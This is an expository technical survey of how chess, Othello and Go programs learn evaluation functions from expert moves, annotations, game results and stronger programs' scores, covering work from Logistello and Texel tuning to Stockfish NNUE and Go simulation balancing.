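Philip Paulsen and Johannes Fürnkranz, at the Technical University of Darmstadt, wanted chess programs that would play like amateurs without random blunders. In *A Moderately Successful Attempt to Train Chess Evaluation Functions of Different Strengths* (2010), they fitted four evaluation functions to players' moves, one for each group of players rated about 1000, 1200, 1400 and 1600. They took one position in every ten plies and paired the player's move with each of about 29 alternatives, which gave between 0.6 and 2.4 million pairs per group.

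They fitted the weights with a ranking support vector machine. This method looks for small weights that score the preferred position in each pair higher by at least a fixed margin. Only pairs that fall short of this margin add to the loss.

In all four functions, a queen was worth little more than five pawns, compared with the usual nine. A rook was worth about 3.3 pawns instead of five, and a bishop about 2.5 instead of three. Paulsen and Fürnkranz guessed that weak players' games are so erratic that winning a queen often doesn't decide them. But the fit used only the players' moves, not the results of their games, so erratic play could affect the weights only through those moves, for instance when players left a queen to be captured.

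The fitting method may also have contributed. Once a move that keeps the queen outscores the alternative by the required margin, that pair of moves no longer raises the queen's value. This would compress the values of the strongest pieces most, and the shortfall did grow from bishop to rook to queen.

The functions differed in strength far less than the players did. With a two-ply search, the function from the 1600 group beat the one from the 1000 group by 63.5 to 36.5, a lead of about 100 rating points. The players were 600 points apart, which implies an expected score of 97 per cent for the stronger group. At four plies, only the function from the 1000 group was clearly weaker than the rest. The program's original hand-set function beat all four at both depths.

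Results on an internet chess server suggest why. In fast games, letting the program search as deeply as time allowed, instead of one ply, raised its rating by 730 to 790 points. Changing the evaluation function made a difference of less than 60 points. Much of an amateur's weakness probably comes from missing simple tactics, which a program tuned on the amateur's moves can still find by searching.

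### Pairs of annotated moves

Fürnkranz next worked with Christian Wirth on expert annotations. Their 2012 paper, *First Steps Towards Learning from Game Annotations*, used a commercial database of more than five million games, of which 86,767 were annotated, many by grandmasters. Whenever an annotator had marked two moves in the same position with different symbols, Wirth and Fürnkranz paired the moves. For example, a move marked "?!" (speculative) was preferred to one marked "??". This produced 190,143 usable pairs.

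To compare settled positions, the researchers followed any continuation the annotator had suggested, then ran a seven-ply search and a quiescence search, and used the positions at the end.

They used the pairs to fit the 16 weights of Cuckoo, a strong open-source chess program, and tested the result against Cuckoo's original weights and against weights drawn at random for every evaluation:

| Weights | Pair accuracy | Elo rating |
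|---|---|---|
| Hand-set | 66.2% | 2966 |
| Fitted to annotations | 65.1% | about 2520–2640 |
| Random | not reported | 2332 |

The fitted function was only about one percentage point less accurate than the original on held-out pairs, but it was more than 300 rating points weaker. By the Elo formula, it would score less than 15 per cent against the original. Pair accuracy was a poor guide to strength here, partly because annotators had thought both moves in a pair worth a comment, while search also has to reject a vast number of moves that no annotator would discuss.

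The learned and hand-set functions were both weighted sums of the same 16 features, so the fitting method could in principle have found the hand-set weights. Those weights were also more accurate, although accuracy was what the method was meant to improve. Sixteen weights are too few to overfit so many pairs badly, and another linear method reached 66.5 per cent on the same data, about one point higher. Part of the problem therefore lay in the fitting method, but the extra point of accuracy might not have closed the gap in playing strength.

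Some features also occurred too rarely to get reliable weights. One of the two bishop features had the same value in both positions in 99.7 per cent of the pairs, and its weight varied widely between samples. Deep Thought's team had run into the same problem with 868 games.

### Pairs of annotated positions

More data had helped in 2012, and in *Preference Learning from Annotated Game Databases*, Wirth and Fürnkranz (2014) enlarged the set of pairs by using the symbols for positions as well as those for moves. They compared all the marked positions within a game but none across games, because one annotator's "moderate advantage" may be another's "decisive advantage". The same database now provided 5.05 million position pairs in addition to the 0.19 million move pairs.

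Functions fitted to position pairs played much better than those fitted to move pairs, and adding the move pairs to the position pairs brought no gain. Part of the advantage may be that position pairs compare different stages of a game, so they can expose errors that sibling positions share. But there were also far more position pairs. Even the smallest set, from a tenth of the games, contained about half a million, more than twice as many as the full set of move pairs.

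Beyond that half million, additional position pairs made little difference, and the function still played worse than Cuckoo's original. Wirth and Fürnkranz noticed that the fitted functions undervalued material. They suggested that this happened because annotators mark only "interesting" positions, whose evaluation is not entirely clear. A position where one side is simply a queen down needs no comment, so the data would contain few examples of how bad that is.

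To test this, the researchers took each position marked as decisive and removed a random piece, other than a pawn or the king, from the losing side. The new position should be even worse for that side than anything an annotator had marked. These artificial positions increased the number of pairs by 60 to 70 per cent, and the functions trained with them beat all the other fitted functions. The benefit levelled off after a quarter of the data, and the hand-set function was still better.

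Wirth and Fürnkranz also tried adding the final positions of games in which a player resigned, ranking them below positions marked as lost, but this did not help. Resignations probably add little information about material because strong players often resign when a loss is certain but still some moves away. By contrast, a position with a rook removed differs from the original in little except material, so comparing the two shows the rook's value directly.

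### Was the choice of positions to blame?

Wirth and Fürnkranz repeated their explanation in *On Learning From Game Annotations* (2015). The experiment with removed pieces supports it, but adding such pairs would help regardless of why the function undervalued material. The experiment shows that the data lacked a useful correction, but does not quite show that the annotators' selection caused the error.

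The results of Gomboc and colleagues make the explanation less certain. About 36 per cent of their positions had a symbol for a decisive advantage, so annotators do not mark only close positions. Tuning on these positions, without artificial examples, also raised the values of the bishop and knight from half a pawn to nearly three pawns. In trials, the values of the rook and queen rose even faster.

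The two findings can still be compatible. A decisive advantage between grandmasters may be no more than a pawn and a half, so even if many positions are decisive, there may be few in which a player is a queen down. Gomboc and colleagues also searched from each position while tuning, and those searches would have included pointless losses of pieces. In 2014 Wirth and Fürnkranz got their best results by following the annotators' suggested lines without extra search, so they trained their function mostly on positions that experts had considered worth reaching.

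The use of a linear model cannot explain the gap by itself, because the much stronger hand-set function was also linear. In the 2012 tests, the best non-linear model reached 68.7 per cent pair accuracy, but the researchers did not try it in games. The choice of features could have contributed indirectly. Deep Thought's team had worried that tuning would distort some weights to make up for missing features, and AI Factory (2012), a developer of game software, warned that this probably affects many weights. For example, if no feature describes a strong attack, the fit can match an annotator's preference for the attack over an extra knight by lowering the value of material. This is a real possibility here, because Cuckoo's king-safety feature depended only on the king's position relative to the rooks. Hand tuning through games would have avoided some of this distortion.

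Inconsistent judgements are another possible cause. Fewer than 0.2 per cent of the move pairs directly contradicted each other, but this is weak evidence of consistency if most pairs occurred only once. Wirth (2017), in *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, later called noise the most substantial problem with human preferences. But random errors should average out as the data grows, and using ten times as many position pairs brought almost no improvement. A consistent bias in what people mark, or in how the features describe it, would explain that result better.

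The most likely explanation is that the data lacked obvious cases and the features could not express what the annotators saw. Shogi researchers filled gaps in expert games with positions from self-play. Developers of reward models face a similar gap when people compare only plausible answers. Wirth and Fürnkranz concluded that annotations should be one stage of training, alongside methods such as self-play.

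### Othello and the form of the comparison

How researchers present choices to a learning program can matter as much as which choices they collect. *Preference Learning for Move Prediction and Evaluation Function Approximation in Othello* (Runarsson and Lucas, 2014) tested this on moves from 1,000 French league games. Othello players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board and turn over opposing discs caught between their own, and the player with more discs at the end wins.

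One method labelled every position after a chosen move as good and every position after a rejected move as bad. The other subtracted the features of the rejected position from those of the chosen one and required the difference in score to exceed a margin. The contrast is clearest when the positions being compared differ in value:

| Position | True value after chosen move | True value after rejected move |
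|---|---|---|
| Winning | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Losing | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The true values satisfy both comparisons, since 0.9 is above 0.8 and 0.2 is above 0.1. But no threshold can separate the chosen moves from the rejected ones, because the rejected move in the winning position, at 0.8, is better than the chosen move in the losing one, at 0.2. Labeling each move separately as chosen or rejected therefore pushes the function away from the true values.

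Runarsson and Lucas also compared two ways of using one function for both players. One let White choose the move with the lowest score, and the other swapped the colours so that the function always scored a move as if Black had made it. The best results came from subtracting features and swapping colours. With 6,561 weights for patterns of four to six squares, this version matched 53 per cent of the experts' moves in another 1,000 games. Swapping colours in effect doubled the number of examples for training each weight.

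Again, a program's strength could not be judged by how often it chose the experts' moves. The function trained on separate labels matched about as many expert moves as one fitted with a Bradley–Terry model, but it played worse. Another program, which had learned from its own games, was among the strongest even though its moves were very different from the experts'.

In a league of 17 programs, the best function trained on expert moves beat every opponent head to head. It defeated its closest rival, which had learned by playing against other programs, by 1,134.5 to 865.5. But the rival scored better against a group of weak programs. Runarsson and Lucas suggested that this was because the rival's training had included much more bad play, while the games of strong players contained few of the positions that bad play leads to.

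## Chess and Othello: fitting evaluations to game results, 1995–2026

An expert's move shows that the expert preferred one position to the few others available on that turn, while a finished game shows who won from every position in it. An evaluation function fitted to game results learns to predict the outcome, so it has to score positions from different games and stages on one scale. This approach succeeded in Othello in the 1990s and spread through computer chess from 2014. Most neural networks in today's chess programs learn from a mixture of game results and another program's scores.

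### Logistello's results-based evaluation

In *Statistical Feature Combination for the Evaluation of Game Positions*, Buro (1995) called fitting to experts' moves "move adaptation" and fitting to labelled positions "value adaptation". He noted that if a program has separate weights for each stage of the game, move adaptation can shift each stage's scores by a different constant, so scores from different stages can't be compared. Buro's Othello program, Logistello, needed such comparisons for its selective searches and for choosing openings.

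Buro used logistic regression, which no one had applied to games before:

probability of winning = 1 / (1 + e^−(w1 × x1 + w2 × x2 + ... + wn × xn)).

The x's are feature values and the w's are their weights. The curve is the same as in the Bradley–Terry model, but the input is one position's score instead of the difference between two, so a constant added to every score no longer cancels. If players win half the games from a certain kind of position, the right score is 0. A function that gives these positions a score of 1 predicts that players win 73 per cent, and fitting to the results will lower the score towards 0.

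Good players all try to maximise the features that matter, so those features vary little in their games, and a statistical fit gives them small weights. Buro therefore used about 60,000 games that early versions of Logistello and another program, Rev, played over two years. The games covered all openings of seven moves, most of which favour one side, and the programs had only five to ten minutes to think. Sometimes one of them blundered away a corner, which Buro compared to losing material for nothing in chess. He wanted these mistakes in the data because without them he could not have estimated what a corner is worth. Wirth and Fürnkranz later removed pieces from annotated chess positions to fill a similar gap in their data.

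Mistakes also make the labels less reliable, because a player can lose from a winning position. Buro had a program solve positions 20 moves before the end and used newer versions of the program to correct obvious errors in the games. He then combined all the games into one tree and passed the results back through it. If Black lost one game from a position but won another by playing a different move there, the position counted as a win for Black. This produced about 2.5 million labelled positions.

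Versions of Logistello with weights from three statistical methods then played 200-game matches against each other. The logistic version scored 61.8 per cent against a quadratic function and 55.3 per cent against Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method for separating two groups. Only the margin over the quadratic function was statistically significant.

*Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning* (Buro, 2000) describes a later version with about 1.2 million weights, each for one arrangement of discs on a small group of squares, such as an edge or a corner. The improvement over the earlier function was equivalent to about two extra plies of search. In August 1997 this version, running on an ordinary PC, beat the human world champion, Takeshi Murakami, 6–0.

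Othello suits this method unusually well because a game lasts at most about 60 moves, and programs could already solve the last 20 or so exactly. As Hoki and Kaneko explain, the labels for earlier stages came from searches that used the functions learned for later stages, so accurate values spread backwards from the endgame. Chess games have no fixed length, and programs can solve only positions with very few pieces.

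### Finding faults by plotting win rates

Game results can also reveal faults in an existing evaluation function. Takeuchi, Kaneko and colleagues (2007), in *Visualization and Adjustment of Evaluation Functions Based on Evaluation Values*, grouped positions from a large database by score and plotted how often players won from each group. In several games the points formed an S-shaped curve. They then drew separate curves for positions with and without a given property. If the curves differ, players win at different rates from positions with the same score, so the function scores that property incorrectly.

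Suppose a chess function ignores opposite-coloured bishops, where each side's only bishop moves on squares that the other's can't reach. This makes it harder to turn an advantage into a win. With invented numbers, White's average results might be:

| Score in pawns | Other positions | Opposite-coloured bishops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| +1 | 64% | 57% |
| +2 | 76% | 64% |
| +3 | 85% | 70% |

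With opposite-coloured bishops, a two-pawn lead is worth only as much as a one-pawn lead in other positions. Halving the score when the bishops are opposite-coloured makes the two curves coincide.

Other faults split the curves differently. If the function ignored how exposed White's king was, White might average 36 per cent at a score of 0 and 50 per cent at +1 in positions where the king was exposed. The whole curve for those positions would lie one pawn to the right, and subtracting a pawn from their scores would correct it. Move agreement could miss both faults, because the positions reached by alternative moves often share them.

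An earlier study in Japanese by Takeuchi, Hayashi and colleagues found a real fault of this kind in shogi. Evaluation functions that did not measure each player's progress separately misjudged positions where the game had progressed further for one player than for the other. When the team added the difference in progress to the function and tuned its weight automatically, the program became stronger in self-play. The 2007 study also confirmed by self-play that automatic adjustment helped in chess and shogi.

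The method depends on someone thinking of the right property to plot. A split may also reflect differences between the players as much as differences between the positions. If stronger players tend to choose a certain structure, it will appear to win more often than it should.

### Texel's tuning method

Several chess programmers were already tuning their evaluation functions by regression on wins and losses when Hoki and Kaneko wrote in March 2014 that, as far as they knew, the method had not produced a decent evaluation function for chess or its relatives. According to Chess Programming Wiki, Arkadiusz Paterek had applied logistic regression in his program Gosu, Miguel Ballicora had proposed it in 2009 from his work on Gaviota, and Amir Ban had described it for Junior in 2012. Peter Österlund's January 2014 account of how he tuned his program Texel made the method popular.

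Chess Programming Wiki's *Texel's Tuning Method* reprints Österlund's account. He took 64,000 very fast games between recent versions of Texel, left out opening-book positions and those where the program had already found a forced mate, and kept the remaining 8.8 million. The method minimises the average error

E = average of (R − p)², with p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−K × q/400)).

R is the game's result, which is 1 if White won, 0.5 for a draw and 0 if Black won. The score q is in hundredths of a pawn from White's point of view, and p is the result predicted from q.

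Before tuning the weights, Österlund set K to 1.13, the value that made the existing function's predictions fit the game results best, and kept it fixed. With this K, a one-pawn lead for White gives a predicted result of 0.66. If White wins, the position contributes (1 − 0.66)², or about 0.12, to the average, E. A draw contributes about 0.02 and a loss 0.43. Doubling every weight and halving K would leave E the same, so fixing K sets the scale of the weights, which expert choices alone do not determine.

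The score q comes from a quiescence search because the fit would otherwise distort the weights to explain results that depended on a pending recapture. The programmer Álvaro Begué suggested replacing each position, before fitting, with the settled position that the quiescence search reaches. *The texel evaluation function optimization algorithm*, a forum post by petero2, quotes his suggestion. With Begué's constant, a one-pawn lead gives an expected result of 0.64, close to Österlund's figure.

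To fit the weights, the program raised one weight by 1 and kept the change if E fell. If not, it tried lowering the weight by 1. It cycled through all the weights until no single change lowered E. With about 400 weights, this usually took less than six hours on a 16-core computer. Österlund guessed that tuning that many weights directly through games would have taken at least ten years.

He measured each round of tuning in 32,000 games:

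| Change | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|
| Tuning most of the weights | 24.6 |
| Adding more weights, in three stages | 12.6 |
| Using positions from newer games | 12.8 |
| Including tactically unsettled positions | 39.4 |
| Separate queen tables for middlegame and endgame | 10.2 |

The largest gain came from the choice of positions. Österlund had at first removed those where the quiescence score differed greatly from the full search score, because he expected them to add noise. Putting them back helped, and he concluded that the function has to evaluate such positions all the time in real games, so it should at least learn their average value. Deep Thought's team had removed similar positions for a similar reason.

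Some of the fitted weights looked odd, such as a penalty of 1.28 pawns for a white queen on b7 in the middlegame. Österlund suggested, without testing it, that a queen usually reaches that square early by taking a "poisoned pawn", after which the opponent wins a pawn back. If so, the penalty would be right on average but badly wrong when the queen was there for another reason. NeuroChess had made a comparable mistake about queens in the centre. Österlund proposed a specific rule for poisoned pawns, so that the weight for the square wouldn't have to account for them.

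Zurichess' *Choosing positions for Texel's Tuning Method* lists Zurichess, Gaviota and Pedone as other programs that had success with the method, but adds that no one knew which positions gave the best weights. Hoki and Kaneko's verdict on chess therefore didn't hold up for long. However, these programs started with features and weights that their developers had already refined. Österlund didn't know whether the gain of nearly 100 points showed that the method was good or that Texel's evaluation had been particularly bad. The gain also doesn't show that results are better training targets than expert moves, since he didn't fit the same features to both.

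### What a result says about a position

A single game result is a noisy label for a position. Suppose White wins 40 per cent of games from a position, draws 40 per cent and loses 20 per cent, so the expected result is 0.60. One game can only give 1, 0.5 or 0, and estimating the average with a standard error of 0.05 would take about 56 games. Regression avoids replaying each position by pooling millions of positions that share features, though this helps only with features that occur often enough.

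The 8.8 million positions in Texel's data also contain less information than 8.8 million independent positions would, because each game supplied about 140 positions with the same label. One late blunder could mislabel all the earlier positions in its game. Österlund regarded the data as 64,000 independent events, which he thought was more than enough to tune 400 weights.

Results also depend on who is playing. Österlund gives the example of king, bishop and knight against a lone king, a theoretical win that requires a difficult technique. If a program doesn't know the technique, all its games with this ending will be drawn. Scoring the ending as a draw then lowers E but can make the evaluation worse. The draw score correctly predicts this program's results, but a stronger program should steer towards the ending.

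Österlund expected the method to work better for knowledge that a program already partly has. A program with no bonus for having both bishops may still win more often with them if its evaluation rewards having many moves. Tuning will then add a bonus for the pair, the program will stop exchanging bishops needlessly, and its next games may show that the pair is worth even more. This may partly explain why positions from newer games added 12.8 points.

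He also worried that the fit could reward features that accompany winning without causing it, as in the story of the program that gave up its queen. Having the program play the training games itself reduces this danger, because it also plays out the bad versions of an idea. The queen on b7 shows that the danger remains when the games contain too few exceptions.

### Tests with thousands of games

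Like higher agreement, a lower E does not prove that a program plays better. In the 2021 forum thread *Tapered Evaluation and MSE (Texel Tuning)*, one programmer called tuning without measuring playing strength "nonsense", and H. G. Muller replied that Texel's method did exactly that. In practice, programmers use the fit to propose weights and then play a match to decide whether to keep them.

Programmers had long estimated strength from small sets of test positions, but according to Chess Programming Wiki, these were too uniform to predict strength reliably. In a match, each mistake counts according to its effect on the result. Match results also reflect the program's speed and how its evaluation and search work together, which move agreement at a fixed depth does not measure. As computers became faster, developers could play enough very short games to detect small differences.

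The open-source chess program Stockfish tests changes on a system called Fishtest, which uses a sequential probability ratio test. Suppose the test compares a gain of 0 rating points with a gain of 2. As games finish, it calculates

L = log(probability of the results if the gain is 2 / their probability if the gain is 0).

The change passes if L reaches 2.94 and fails if L falls to −2.94. At 2.94, the results are 19 times as probable under the larger gain. These limits keep the risk of a wrong decision to about 5 per cent in either direction. The match stops as soon as L reaches either limit, so clear improvements and clear failures need relatively few games.

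Confirming a small improvement can take a great many games. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260218-0458* (2026) records a test of a change that only made part of Stockfish's code faster. The change passed after 262,880 games, with 68,379 wins, 67,747 losses and 126,754 draws. The new version scored 50.12 per cent, a lead of about 0.8 Elo points. On the test's own scale, which adjusts for how much results vary, the gain was about 1.7 points, close enough to 2 for the change to pass.

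However, match results are a poor measure of how a program handles positions that hardly ever occur in games. In *Hi... I'm working on engine research*, a forum thread started by FireDragon761138 (2025), a participant writing as syzygy defended judging programs this way, arguing that every program makes mistakes somewhere and that one designed to avoid all of them would be hundreds of points weaker and so make more mistakes in practical play. This is a good reason to judge a playing program by its games, but it is less helpful to someone who uses the program to analyse an unusual position.

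Matches also don't show whether a score has the right size. According to lecture material from the University at Buffalo, a program can rescale its evaluations in any way that preserves the order of the moves, and Stockfish was notorious for giving very high scores to moderate advantages. To fix this, its developers rescaled the displayed score in version 15.1, in 2022, so that +1 meant a 50 per cent chance of winning against an equal opponent. They had to check the new scale against game results, because the rescaling didn't change how Stockfish played.

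### Learning from a stronger program's scores

Stockfish replaced most of its hand-designed evaluation with a neural network in 2020. The design, called NNUE (for "efficiently updatable neural network"), came from Yu Nasu's work on shogi two years earlier. The network has a list of numbers for each feature, and its first layer adds together the lists for the features present on the board. When a piece moves, the program subtracts the lists for the features that disappeared and adds those for the new ones, without recalculating the whole sum. The later layers are small, so the network is fast enough for a search that evaluates millions of positions a second.

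Training needs a target for each position. Stockfish's training software can mix a stronger or deeper evaluation with the result of the game:

target = λ × (expected result according to the teacher's score) + (1 − λ) × (actual result).

If the teacher's expected score is 0.70, the game was drawn and λ is 0.8, the target is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.66. The teacher's score is much less noisy than a single result, but training on it alone would also copy the teacher's errors. The results can correct some of these errors, provided the players didn't share them.

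Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program with a much larger network that learned from self-play, has been an important source of training data for Stockfish. The Stockfish 14 release notes credit a collaboration with Leela's developers as one of two major steps towards more accurate evaluation. They put the new version at least 400 Elo points ahead of Stockfish 7, a leading program in 2016, although better search also contributed. When it released version 17, the Stockfish team called Leela's open data essential for training its networks. For version 18, the developers automated a sequence of training stages that can use more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela.

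Like expert moves, a teacher's scores come from a stronger player, but they assign each position a value. If the scores are accurate, even an error shared by sibling positions raises the training loss. The student can also learn about positions that no expert would choose to reach, as long as the teacher scores them.

A more accurate network can play worse if it is slower, because the engine has time to evaluate fewer positions. In August 2026, the Stockfish team adopted a network that was slightly slower than its predecessor but did better in games with very long thinking times, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026). Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 points on version 18. Its release notes describe another new network, from which the developers had removed redundant features about threats between pieces.

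### Fortresses and blocked positions

A fortress is a position in which one side is far behind in material but the opponent can't make progress. Piece values are misleading here, and search doesn't help much, because the stronger side always has another harmless move that keeps its material. The program can keep reporting a large advantage until the rules make the game a draw.

In 2017 the Penrose Institute publicised an extreme case, a composed position in which Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns against a king and four pawns. Black leads by 29 pawns by Shannon's piece values. But White's pawns lock in the queen and rooks, and all three bishops move on dark squares, so White's king can stay safe by moving between light squares. People could see the draw, while chess programs reported a winning advantage for Black. Games almost never contain three bishops on the same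 colour, so game results and match tests would be unlikely to expose the fault.

Blocked positions in ordinary games cause a milder version of the problem, which Crafty had handled with a heavy penalty for blocked pawns. Stockfish addresses the lack of progress more directly. Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw if each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Stockfish gradually reduces its score as this count rises, to about half by the time the draw can be claimed, so it will prefer a line that makes progress if it has one. The reduction doesn't help it recognise a fortress at the outset, when the count is still low.

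Stockfish also has a more flexible remedy called correction history. According to the Stockfish 18 release notes, the search uses it to adjust evaluations to patterns found along the way. The program compares a position's static evaluation with the result of searching it and stores the difference under a feature of the position, such as its pawn structure. It then applies part of that difference to other positions with the same feature. For instance, if positions with a certain locked pawn structure have static scores around +3 but searches keep returning about +1, the program might lower the next such position's score to +2.

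This corrects errors that sibling positions share, since one pawn structure can persist through thousands of positions in a search. Samuel's 1959 learner also adjusted static scores towards searched ones, but Stockfish's corrections are temporary and leave the network's weights unchanged. Both methods have the same weakness, because if the search never finds the draw, the static and searched scores will agree and the program will have nothing to correct. According to its release notes, Stockfish now evaluates fortresses significantly better than before, but the notes include no figures and no claim that the problem is solved.

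### Opposite-coloured bishops

Deep Thought 2 needed a software patch to recognise opposite-coloured bishops. Later programs could use a multiplier, like the one in the invented example above. Stockfish 8, released in 2016, multiplied the endgame part of the score by 31/64 when each side had only pawns and one bishop and the bishops were on opposite colours. It used 9/64 if only one pawn was left on the board, and 46/64 if there were other pieces, which give the stronger side more ways to attack.

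Opposite-colored bishops reduce the advantage of whichever side is ahead, so a fixed bonus or penalty would not have worked as well as a multiplier. It would have made an even position look worse for one side. A weighted sum can't represent this effect unless someone supplies the multiplier. A neural network can learn it from examples, which is one advantage of replacing the hand-written rules, but a developer can no longer check the result by looking up a single number.

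### Several winning moves

A function can also predict results very well but be unable to choose between moves. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, a 2024 paper from Google DeepMind, reports such a case. The researchers trained a 270-million-parameter network on about 15 billion evaluations by Stockfish 16. The network estimated the winning chance after each legal move, and the program played the move with the highest estimate, without looking further ahead. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess.

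In won positions, though, the network sometimes failed to finish the game. Mate in three and mate in thirty both have a winning chance of nearly 100 per cent, so the training targets barely favoured the quicker one. If the network switched plans on every move, it might never complete one. Its input also left out the earlier moves of the game, so it could allow a draw by repetition.

The researchers added a rule for these cases. If the network gave its top five moves winning chances above 99 per cent and Stockfish confirmed this, the program played Stockfish's choice among them. The rule helped the program finish won games, but it relied on search, which the experiment was meant to avoid. An expert's choice between two winning moves would have supplied some of the missing information, because strong players usually prefer the simpler win.

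Stockfish can find forced mates by search, but a slow win counts as much as a quick one in its match tests, so its developers have little reason to shorten games it will win anyway. In the forum thread on engine research, Uri Blass reported that an old version of the program Wasp mated faster than Stockfish in all of his tests in which one side started with an extra queen. These were one user's informal tests, but the result is plausible given how Stockfish is tested.

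## Go: predicting expert moves and judging positions, 2007–2026

Chess and shogi programs can start from piece values, but Go programs can't, because all stones are alike. Players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid, capture enemy stones by surrounding them, and try to enclose more territory than the opponent. A group of stones may be worth a great deal or nothing, depending on whether the opponent can eventually capture it. Go programmers learned to predict experts' moves fairly well from game records, but had to get position values from other sources.

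### Ratings for move patterns

Rémi Coulom (2007), in *Computing Elo Ratings of Move Patterns in the Game of Go*, treated each expert move as a contest that the chosen move had won against all the other legal moves. He described moves by features such as the shape of the surrounding stones and the distance from the previous move, and gave each feature a rating. A move's rating is the product of its features' ratings, and

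probability of a move = its rating / sum of the ratings of all legal moves.

With only two legal moves, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

In Coulom's fit, capturing to rescue threatened stones had a rating of 30.68, extending threatened stones 11.37, playing right beside the previous move 4.32, and playing far away from it 0.21. Suppose a position has only three legal moves: a rescuing capture and an extension, both right beside the previous move, and a distant move. Ignoring other features, their ratings are 30.68 × 4.32 = 132.5, 11.37 × 4.32 = 49.1 and 0.21. The model's probabilities are 73 per cent for the capture, 27 per cent for the extension and 0.1 per cent for the distant move.

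Coulom fitted the ratings in about an hour, using 652 games between strong players on an internet server. In 551 games from the following month, players chose the top-rated move 34.9 per cent of the time. That is close to the 37 per cent that Bonanza reached in shogi, although a Go position has far more legal moves. But a program that always played the top-rated move was "a terribly weak Go player", in Coulom's words. It made some good-looking moves and also huge blunders.

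The ratings also give no indication of who is ahead, since they only compare the moves available in the same position.

### Evaluation by playouts

Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, judged a position by having a fast move chooser play both sides to the end of the game many times and counting the wins. If Black won 60 of 100 playouts, the position's value for Black was 0.60. A tree search then used most of the further playouts on the moves that had done best so far. This method is called Monte Carlo search, and rollouts in backgammon programs work in much the same way.

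Like other values based on results, these can be compared across positions. However, they measure what happens when the move chooser plays both sides, which may be very different from what happens with good play.

Coulom used a reduced set of patterns, quick enough for playouts, to make highly rated moves more likely there. He used the full set to limit the search to the highest-rated moves at first, adding others as the number of playouts grew. On a 9×9 board, Crazy Stone won 38 per cent of its games against the program GNU Go without patterns, 68 per cent with patterns in the playouts, and 91 per cent with both uses. On the full board, it lost all 192 games without patterns and all 192 with patterns only in the playouts. It won 37.5 per cent when patterns also limited the search, and 57 per cent with four times as much thinking time. Predicting expert moves was very useful for deciding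 which moves to examine, even though playing the predicted moves without search produced a weak player.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Go programmers found that using stronger moves in playouts sometimes made the whole program weaker. In *Monte-Carlo Simulation Balancing*, Silver and Tesauro (2009) suggested that stronger moves do not necessarily produce better position values, because a playout can contain many mistakes and still give the right value on average if the two sides' mistakes roughly cancel out.

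Suppose a position is worth 2 points to Black with best play, and each player has one move left. Chooser A always picks the best move for Black, but half the time it picks a move for White that loses 6 points. Chooser B makes a 6-point mistake half the time for each player.

| Chooser | Equally likely results for Black | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 8 | 5 |
| B | 2, 8, −4, 2 | 2 |

A makes half as many mistakes as B, but its average is 3 points too high, while B's is exactly right. More playouts will not correct A's error. If Black could instead reach a position that A correctly values at 4, a program using A would still choose the current position and give up 2 points.

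Imitating experts can cause this kind of error. To save a group, White might need to play an ugly shape that experts usually avoid. A move chooser trained on expert games will rarely play it, so White loses the group in most playouts, even though a competent player would always save it.

Small errors can also build up over a long playout. In an artificial game, Silver and Tesauro simulated 100 moves from an even position. When one player loses an average of 0.1 points per move and the other loses 0.2, their expected losses after 50 moves each are 5 and 10 points, so the average result is off by 5. When both lose an average of 0.5 points per move, each is expected to lose 25 points, and the average result is correct. Individual playouts vary more in the second case, but averaging many of them reduces the effect of that variation.

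Silver and Tesauro defined the strength of a chooser by the average squared error of its moves. For balance, they added up the errors over a playout, averaged the totals over many playouts from the same position, and squared this average. The result is the squared difference between the playouts' average result and the true value. Their training method, simulation balancing, reduces this difference directly:

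change in weights = step size × (target value − average playout result) × gradient.

Moving the weights along the gradient makes Black win more playouts. If Black wins too many, the difference is negative, so the weights move the other way. The program estimates the average and the gradient from separate batches of playouts, because chance results in a shared batch would bias their product.

The two researchers tested this on 5×5 and 6×6 boards, with 107 weights for small patterns of stones. The targets came from deep searches by the Go program Fuego. They compared simulation balancing with imitation of an expert's moves and with reinforcement learning, in which the chooser learned to win games by itself. Each chooser then played in two ways, directly and inside a simple search that ran 100 playouts for every legal move. The Elo ratings on each board were:

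| Move chooser | 5×5, direct | 5×5, search | 6×6, direct | 6×6, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 1031 | 0 | 970 |
| Imitation | 671 | 1107 | 569 | 1047 |
| Reinforcement learning, stopped early | 816 | 1234 | 531 | 1104 |
| Reinforcement learning, full run | 947 | 1159 | 850 | 1023 |
| Simulation balancing | 719 | 1367 | 658 | 1301 |
| Fuego's hand-made patterns | 356 | 689 | 374 | 785 |

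The balanced chooser was more than 190 points weaker than the fully trained reinforcement learner when each played directly. In search, it was more than 200 points stronger than the reinforcement learner and about 250 points stronger than the chooser trained by imitation. Continued reinforcement learning improved the learner's direct play but weakened the search that used it. The learner's evaluation error had started to rise after about 20,000 training games, probably because its moves became too predictable to produce a representative range of playouts. Fuego's patterns, designed for larger boards, gave worse results in search than random moves did.

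Balancing was trained on the values of positions, which expert moves don't provide. Its advantage over imitation therefore reflects both the training goal and the kind of data.

### Simulation balancing in a full program

In *Monte-Carlo Simulation Balancing in Practice*, Huang, Coulom and Lin tried the method on the 9×9 board in Erica, a strong Go program. Erica's playouts used 2,051 patterns, each covering a 3×3 area, and seven features related to the previous move. The existing weights had been learned with Coulom's method from 1.4 million positions in strong players' games. For the new weights, the researchers took 5,000 positions from Erica's games against itself and had Erica evaluate each with 100,000 playouts, so they didn't need a stronger program.

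| Weights for the playouts | Games won against Fuego |
|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 6.8% |
| Fitted to strong players' moves | 68.9% |
| Fitted to moves in the 5,000 self-play positions | 40.9% |
| Simulation balancing | 77.9% |

The gain over the old weights is equivalent to about 80 Elo points. The 77.9 per cent was among the best results from several settings and training lengths, but most longer runs with good settings also ended above 73 per cent. Imitating the moves played in the same positions worked much worse (third row), so the positions themselves were not the source of the gain.

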